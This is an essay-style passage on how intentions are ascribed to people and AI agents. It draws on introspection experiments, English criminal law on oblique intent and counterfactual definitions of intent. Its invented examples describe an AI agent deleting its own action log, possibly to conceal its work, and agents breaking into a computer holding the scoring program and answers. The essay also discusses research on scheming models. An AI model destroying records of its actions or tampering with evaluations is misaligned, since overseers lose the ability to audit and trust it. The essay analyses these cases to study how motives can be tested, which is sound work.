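Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Training a model to choose like Macbeth might also have trained it to describe Macbeth's tastes, without drawing on whatever drives its choices. The experiment also lacks an outsider who has seen all the choices, which the study of people included. The original models are a weaker comparison because they had seen none of the choices. Still, the result shows that a model's account of its own choices can be more than a plausible story.

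### Did you mean to say that?

Plunkett and colleagues asked about lasting preferences. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in 2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether a model can report its current state. He injected the pattern for a concept into a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. The model succeeded only if it said yes, named the concept and stayed coherent.

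*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 recognised an injected concept about 20 per cent of the time and almost never reported one when nothing had been injected. They succeeded most often when Lindsey injected the concept about two thirds of the way through the network's layers. When the concept was injected in later layers, the model sometimes recognised it only after writing the word, and could have inferred it by reading its own output.

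Lindsey also used the method to test something closer to an intention. Suppose a conversation is about a painting, and a researcher inserts the word "bread" as the model's reply, then asks the model whether it meant to say that. The model usually calls the word a mistake. Lindsey found that adding the matching concept to the model's inner states from before the reply made it more likely to accept the word as intended.

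The visible conversation is the same either way, so the model's verdict depended partly on what was active beforehand, not only on whether the word fits the text. But the injection may have made bread seem relevant, so that the word looked less out of place, without the model checking anything like an earlier intention. Injecting the concept only after the reply would help separate these explanations.

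Later research supports the finding about injected concepts but shows its limits. Macar and colleagues mention a replication in an open Qwen model, and a study in which a little extra training enabled models to detect an injection with up to 95.5 per cent accuracy, but to name the concept only 71.2 per cent of the time. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that models can also detect injections made earlier. In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), a separate program trained to describe a model's activations named relevant concepts much more often than the model did. A model can therefore have some access to its own states and still describe them less well than a separate program does.

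### What an accurate account depends on

A model's plausible account of its reasons can be right by luck, so researchers can test it by changing what drives the answer and seeing whether the account changes too. In Plunkett and colleagues' study, the random weights affected both what the models chose and what they reported. In many of the hint experiments, the hint changed the model's answer, but the reasons it gave never mentioned the hint.

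If a model can't reach an answer without certain reasoning steps, those steps are at least part of the true explanation for the answer. But if it could have answered immediately, it could give almost any plausible argument, and the answer wouldn't show whether that argument had produced it.

An account can depend on an inner state and still be wrong. After the injection, the model accepts "bread" because of a state it is in, but that state played no part in producing the word, which the researcher inserted. An accurate account has to depend on the same state that produced the answer.

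## How should intentions be ascribed to people and to artificial agents?

Nobody can change a state in a defendant's brain and see whether he would still have acted as he did. But courts have to decide what people intended, because the same death can be murder, manslaughter or an accident depending on the answer.

### Aiming at a result and foreseeing it

In everyday speech, people intend what they are aiming at, but the law can also count results they foresee as virtually certain. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, discusses an example from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. A man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. Killing people is not his purpose, but he knows that everyone on board is virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes. Lawyers say that he directly intends to get the money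 and obliquely intends the deaths. In English law, oblique intention can be enough for murder. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have adopted at least in part, similarly distinguishes acting with a purpose from acting with knowledge that a result is practically certain.

The leading English case is *R v Woollin* (1998). Stephen Woollin threw his three-month-old son on to a hard surface, and the boy died of a fractured skull. The prosecution did not claim that Woollin wanted to kill or seriously injure him. The trial judge told the jury they could find an intention to cause serious injury if Woollin had realised there was a "substantial risk" of it, and they convicted him of murder. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, replaced the conviction with one for manslaughter. Under the direction it approved, a jury may not find intention in such a case unless death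 or serious injury was a virtual certainty and the defendant realised this. Legum's *R v. Woollin*, a summary for students, quotes Lord Steyn's reason, that "substantial risk" blurred the line between intention and recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk.

The law is less clear about whether foreseeing a virtual certainty is a kind of intention or only evidence of one. *Woollin: more on foresight and all that*, a legal commentary, finds both ideas in an earlier case, *Moloney*. Lord Bridge treated foresight as evidence in that case, but made an exception for results the person knows to be inevitable. His example was a man who boards a plane to Manchester to escape his pursuers. The man intends to travel to Manchester, even if it is the last place he wants to be.

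Jurors mostly rely on conduct to decide what someone aimed at or foresaw. If the bomber insured the plane a week earlier and made sure he wasn't on board, this suggests that he wanted the money and knew what the bomb would do. Since 1967, English law has barred juries from assuming that a person intended a result merely because it was a natural and probable consequence of the act. They have to consider all the evidence, including the defendant's own account, which they are free to disbelieve.

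### Which view does the law need?

Jurors use a method close to the interpretation view, since they ascribe the aims and beliefs that make best sense of what the defendant did. The method still works even though people often misreport their reasons, because jurors don't have to take anyone's word. But the law is incompatible with the most sweeping rationalisation view, on which nobody has a goal until after acting, because a claim such as "he did it for the insurance" could then never be true.

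Intention doesn't require a detailed plan in law either. Someone can form an intention to kill in a moment, with no idea of what to do next.

It is harder to say whether the law needs inner causes. The woman who went out to post a letter showed her goal in many ways over a whole morning, but Woollin's conviction depended on what he had realised during a few seconds. Two fathers could make the same movement when only one realised what it would do. A defender of the interpretation view can plausibly say that the two would have answered differently if someone had shouted a warning, but something in them presumably explains that difference. So the law seems to need states that exist at the time of the act and can affect conduct, but it does not need each intention to have its own place in the brain.

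### What if the outcome were already secured?

Researchers who study artificial agents want a definition of intention that they can test. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) starts from the example of Alice, who waters her plants to make them grow. If they were going to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends to make them grow.

More exactly, suppose an agent chooses action a, and that a brings about outcome o. The agent intended o if there was another action, a′, such that

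value of a ≤ value of a′ with o secured

The values are the agent's own, calculated from what it believes. In Ashton's version of the aircraft example, for instance, the owner can plant the bomb or go shopping. The insurance payout is worth 100 to him and the shopping trip 1. Ashton does not say how much the owner minds the deaths, so suppose they count as −10.

| What happens whatever he does | Value of planting the bomb | Value of going shopping |
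|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 90 | 1 |
| He gets the payout | 90 | 101 |
| The plane explodes, which leads to the payout and the deaths | 90 | 91 |
| The passengers die, but he gets no payout unless he plants the bomb | 90 | −9 |

If the bomber were guaranteed the payout anyway, he would do better to leave the bomb at home and go shopping, so he intends to get the payout. He also intends the explosion, as a means to the payout. He doesn't intend the deaths, because a guarantee of the deaths alone would give him no reason to leave the bomb at home.

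Ward and colleagues want this result, since they set out to define only direct intention. But it would be dangerous for a court to rely on that definition alone, and Ashton had already pointed out the same gap in two earlier definitions of this kind. He suggests adding that an agent obliquely intends a side effect if it thinks the side effect is nearly certain, either given the act or given that the act succeeds. The second condition covers a bomb with only a 1.5 per cent chance of going off, because although the passengers will probably live, they will die if the owner gets what he wants. A court could apply this addition without knowing what the agent values, so oblique intention may be easier to prove.

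Ward and colleagues also allow for people who act for several reasons at once. In their example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax, and no single benefit would be enough. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs her 5, so that giving is worth 7. If one benefit were guaranteed whether or not she gave, keeping her money would be worth only 4, and she would still give. If two were guaranteed, keeping it would be worth 8, and she would stop. Ward and colleagues therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that would change her choice if all of them were guaranteed, but not if any were left out. All three benefits pass this test, but the charity's newsletter, which she also gets, fails it because she doesn't care about it.

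Since nobody can read an agent's values directly, Ward and colleagues offer a second version based on behaviour. An observer guarantees the outcome in the real situation and checks whether the agent then acts differently. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent would choose the best course after every possible change and switches only when it gains by doing so. No person meets these conditions, and a language model meets them only roughly at best.

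An older experiment with the video game CoinRun is the clearest example of this test. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the trained agent, the agent still went on to the end of the level. Getting the coin was apparently not its reason for going there, although anyone who had watched only the training levels would have thought so.

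### Why did the agent delete the log?

In an invented example, a company uses an AI agent to process files. Near the end of the job, the agent often deletes a log of its actions. The deletion might be a way to free disk space or to get rid of the record. An engineer runs the same job 100 times under each of three conditions.

| Condition | Runs in which the agent deletes the log |
|---|---|
| Ordinary job, with the disk almost full | 80 of 100 |
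| Plenty of disk space already free | 4 of 100 |
| Disk almost full, but a second copy of the log is stored elsewhere | 79 of 100 |

The second condition applies the definition directly. Deleting the log would free up space, and when the agent already has that space, it almost always leaves the log alone. This also counts against concealment being a sufficient reason to delete the log, because the log was just as revealing when the disk was empty.

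In the third condition, the copy means that deleting one record no longer removes the information, instead of guaranteeing its removal. An agent that wanted the record gone would have no reason to delete only one copy, so it should either give up or delete both. But the agent carries on as before. This suggests that removing the record wasn't even a necessary part of its reason, whereas each of Alice's benefits might have been a necessary part of hers.

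The engineer should conclude that the agent deletes the log to free space, but with some reservations. The third condition is informative only if the agent knew about the copy. Suppose the agent wants to hide its work but deletes the log only when a full disk gives it an excuse. It would behave as in the second row, and if it never noticed the copy, as in the third row too. The engineer could check by mentioning the copy in the instructions. She could also secure the removal of the record directly, by arranging for every entry to be blanked out at midnight while the file stays the same size. (If the whole file were going to disappear, that would free the space too, and the test couldn't separate the two goals.)

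The results also don't rule out that concealment matters in a minority of runs. With 100 runs in each condition, a fall from 80 to 79 is compatible with a real fall of up to about 12 percentage points. The four deletions with an empty disk remain unexplained. "To free space" could mean to finish the job, to stop a warning from appearing, or to follow a rule about full disks. Testing more conditions could distinguish some of these aims, but only if the experimenters thought of those conditions.

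Changing the situation can also change more than the engineer meant to. Ward and colleagues give an example with GPT-4, a model from 2023. A user asked it to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. The test, applied mechanically, implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him. But the added sentence may have done more than establish that he already knew. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until he named the explosive, or the name may have made avoiding harm count for more than being helpful.

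Even a perfect result would not settle what the agent foresaw. An agent that deletes a log to free space may well represent the fact that it is destroying the only record. If so, it would obliquely intend to destroy that record under Ashton's addition, and an auditor who needed the record would have good reason to care.

### Do language models have intentions at all?

On a modest reading, the engineer's conclusion summarises what the agent does under various conditions. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model could literally intend something.

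Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide the question into whether language models have inner representations of the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. On the first, they review the main philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models satisfy a key condition from each. One example is a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

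They are much less sure about dispositions to act. In their view, these depend on whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting a goal. They find its behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. They seem right to focus their doubt on dispositions. A model that recommends saving in one conversation and spending in the next, because the user phrased the question differently, may represent money well without having any goal about what people do with it.

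Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, begin with the opposite idea, that language models only pass on what people have written, as a printing press or a library does. They defend this idea even for new sentences. For example, a simple program might replace "Shakespeare" in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with another name from its data. "Plato was born in 1564" is false and may never have been written before, but it gets its meaning from the human sentences it came from.

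The harder case for the library view is a model that makes up a new name for a new thing, because the model can't have inherited the name's reference from a human writer. If the model had beliefs and intentions, there would be no puzzle about how the name refers. On the interpretation view (also called interpretationism), having such states just means behaving in a way that they explain well. Lederman and Mahowald argue that if this view is correct, there is evidence that language models have intentions. They don't claim that it is correct, and they stress that a system could have intentions in this sense without being conscious or intelligent, and without any part that corresponds to a particular intention.

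Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reason in the other direction. They argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only because of what the speaker intends. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying kind of bat, and says that a bat is stuck there. It is actually a cricket bat. Most people would say that she was wrong, even though her words are true in another sense of "bat", so her intention must have settled what she said. Hattiangadi and Schoubye then argue that language models lack suitable intentions because of how they process information and because they learn only from text. They conclude that the models' output is strictly meaningless, although readers can still learn from it.

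Both papers connect meaning with intentions, and the dispute is over which to take as given. Someone who thinks a model's new name obviously refers to something will be inclined to credit the model with an intention, while someone sure that models have no intentions will deny that the name refers. The argument from text is weaker now that many models also learn from images. The argument about processing can be at least partly tested. Researchers could look for a state that separates the two senses of "bat" before the model writes the word, then change that state and see whether the next sentence is about the animal or the cricket bat. If the change switched the sense, that state would play part of the role that Sita's intention plays. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still reply that selecting a sense is not the same as intending to tell somebody something.

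List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, offers a test that is less tied to language. He asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to regard a system as an agent that acts on goals, has alternatives to choose from, and controls what it does. He points out that economics, history and the law could not do without such explanations of people. If they are indispensable, that is a reason to think human agency is real, and List would apply the same standard to machines. He thinks many people will find Dennett's version too dependent on the interpreter. List's third condition, control, requires the agent's goals and beliefs to make a causal difference to what it does. Predicting a system successfully is therefore not enough, and steering experiments are relevant. List does not claim that any present system passes.

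Intentions may be easiest to check in systems that keep their goals in writing. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses agents in Smallville, a simulated town built in 2023. Each agent consists of a language model and a file of sentences that record its observations, goals and plans. The program regularly feeds important sentences from the file back into the model, which uses them to write a plan for the day and revise it as things happen. One agent, whose file included the goal of giving a Valentine's Day party, went round the town inviting the residents, asked what they would like to do, and used their suggestions.

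Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that on most leading theories such agents have beliefs and desires. The sentence about the party is the best candidate for the desire, much as Otto's notebook entry was for his belief about the museum. Anyone can open the file, replace "party" with "concert" and run the town again. If the agent then asks the neighbours about music, the sentence was a cause of what it did. It was also a tool in the tool view's sense, since the agent consulted and added to its file as it acted. But if the model ignored the sentence, or pursued something that nobody had written down, the file would be a poor guide to the agent's goals.

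### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any of these tests can measure goals objectively. Similar goals are difficult to tell apart, and another problem arises when several agents act at once. For example, two mice compete for a piece of cheese, and one sees the other walk away from it. The second mouse may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. To work out its goal, the first mouse has to consider what the second expects the first to think, and so on. In general, the calculations soon become too large to carry out. They argue that looking inside the system doesn't avoid the difficulty, because researchers who train a probe to detect goal-directedness have to start with examples they have already decided to call goal-directed. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness only shows how well a formal model fits a system, and they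 recommend simulating groups of agents to study how goal-directed behaviour arises.

This is a strong objection to giving an agent a single score for goal-directedness, but a weaker one to comparing two stated goals. The engineer can learn that free disk space changes what the agent does, and that a second copy of the log does not, without listing everything the agent might want. Her interests affect which hypotheses she chooses, but not the figures of 4 and 79.

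People are also too ready to see intentions. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare seeing a mind in fluent text to seeing a face in a cloud. They add that the impression may persist even in people who know they are talking to a program.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) give a similar warning about research on whether AI systems scheme, that is, covertly pursue goals their developers don't share. They compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan, and some people took this as a new name for swans, though she may have been naming the water and the bird separately. Summerfield and colleagues think the ape research relied too much on anecdotes, credited the animals too readily with human traits and lacked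 a clear theory, and that research on scheming risks the same mistakes.

The deleted log shows how this can happen. Suppose that in 3 of the 80 deletions the agent wrote, "Now nobody will see this." A report that printed only those three transcripts would seem to prove concealment. Given the table, concealment is a much less likely explanation, and a model's written reasoning is in any case an unreliable guide to why it acted.

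Researchers who study scheming can reasonably reply that they are often looking for something rare. One transcript can't show how often a model does something or why, but it does show that the model can do it, and for a sufficiently harmful act that may be reason enough to take precautions. The criticism applies only to selected examples presented without a comparison, and researchers can answer it by reporting all the runs and by changing what the supposed scheme would achieve.

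### Inferring a motive after the event

Often nobody has run such an experiment beforehand. In another invented case, a company tests a group of AI agents on a set of problems, and some of them break into a computer that holds the scoring program and the answers. Investigators later conclude that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

The investigators can draw on what the agents did, what they wrote in their reasoning and the messages they sent one another, but each kind of evidence has a weakness. An agent curious about the scoring and an agent after the answers could do many of the same things, so their actions help to tell them apart only where they would have looked for different material. Written reasoning is more direct evidence of motive, but it may leave out what mattered. Messages are better evidence in one respect, because other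 agents may act on a message even if it misstates the sender's reason, and its content then helps to explain what they did. Because agents can influence one another in this way, one that joined in may have had no motive beyond going along with the others, which is the problem of the two mice on a larger scale.

The two motives may also be compatible. An agent might want to understand the scoring in order to get a high score, and under the definition that Ward and colleagues propose, it would intend both. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that the agents seemed more interested in the scoring. Researchers could test the investigators' conclusion by repeating the evaluation in a sealed copy of the original setting, explaining the scoring program to some agents in advance and giving others the answers. If the conclusion is right, the explanation should remove most of the agents'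 interest in breaking in. The answers should remove less of it, unless the agents wanted only a high score.

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes a more formal way to assess intention after an autonomous system has caused unintended harm. Investigators would calculate how much power the system had over the outcome and how far it behaved as if it intended that outcome. They would also generate variations on the original situation to gather more evidence. This would be easier for a simulated car than for a large group of agents exchanging messages.

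### Responsibility without a stable intention

An artificial agent may have no stable intention. It might delete a log in half of all runs for no reason that anyone can find, or switch from one aim to another within a single job. People can be like this too, and courts usually deal with it by considering what the person intended at the moment of the act. A man who decides to hit someone and regrets it a second later still intended the blow.

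A supporter of the inner-cause view can say the same about a machine. Its aim may vary between runs but still be definite each time, just as a person can want different things on different days. If researchers found such a state and showed that it produced the deletion, the agent would have intended it, however unusual it was. If they found none, there would be no intention to blame, and the question would be whether the people who built or deployed the agent were responsible.

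On the interpretation view, by contrast, a single run may contain too little behaviour to form a pattern. There may then be no fact about the agent's purpose in that run, only facts about what it did and what it could foresee. A court judging a person could often rely on those facts, because oblique intention and recklessness depend on foresight and not on purpose. If an artificial agent also doesn't reliably anticipate the results of its acts, a court would have little to judge beyond the acts themselves.

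The rationalisation view mainly affects how investigators should treat the agent's own account. On this view, an apology or a confession is poor evidence of why the agent acted. But the account may still influence what the agent does next, so it is worth checking whether an agent that has promised to keep its logs deletes fewer of them than one that has not.

On the tool view, many people and systems may have contributed to an intention that formed during the job. The user wrote the instructions, a developer supplied the file in which the agent kept its goals, and other agents sent it messages. An investigator would try changing each of these to see which made a difference, and the people who controlled the important ones would bear more of the responsibility. Freire and colleagues use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence while people set its objectives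 and the limits on its use. One can use the term without denying the system's capacities or holding it morally responsible.

In one respect it matters little which view is right. The agent in the invented example deleted the log in 4 of 100 runs even with plenty of disk space, and perhaps nobody will ever find out why. But a company that knows this rate and gives the agent 100 such jobs can work out the chance of losing at least one log:

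1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰ = 0.98

The agent may have had no settled intention in any of these runs, and it was unlikely to delete a log in any given one. But the company could foresee that the agent would almost certainly delete a log in at least one of the hundred jobs.
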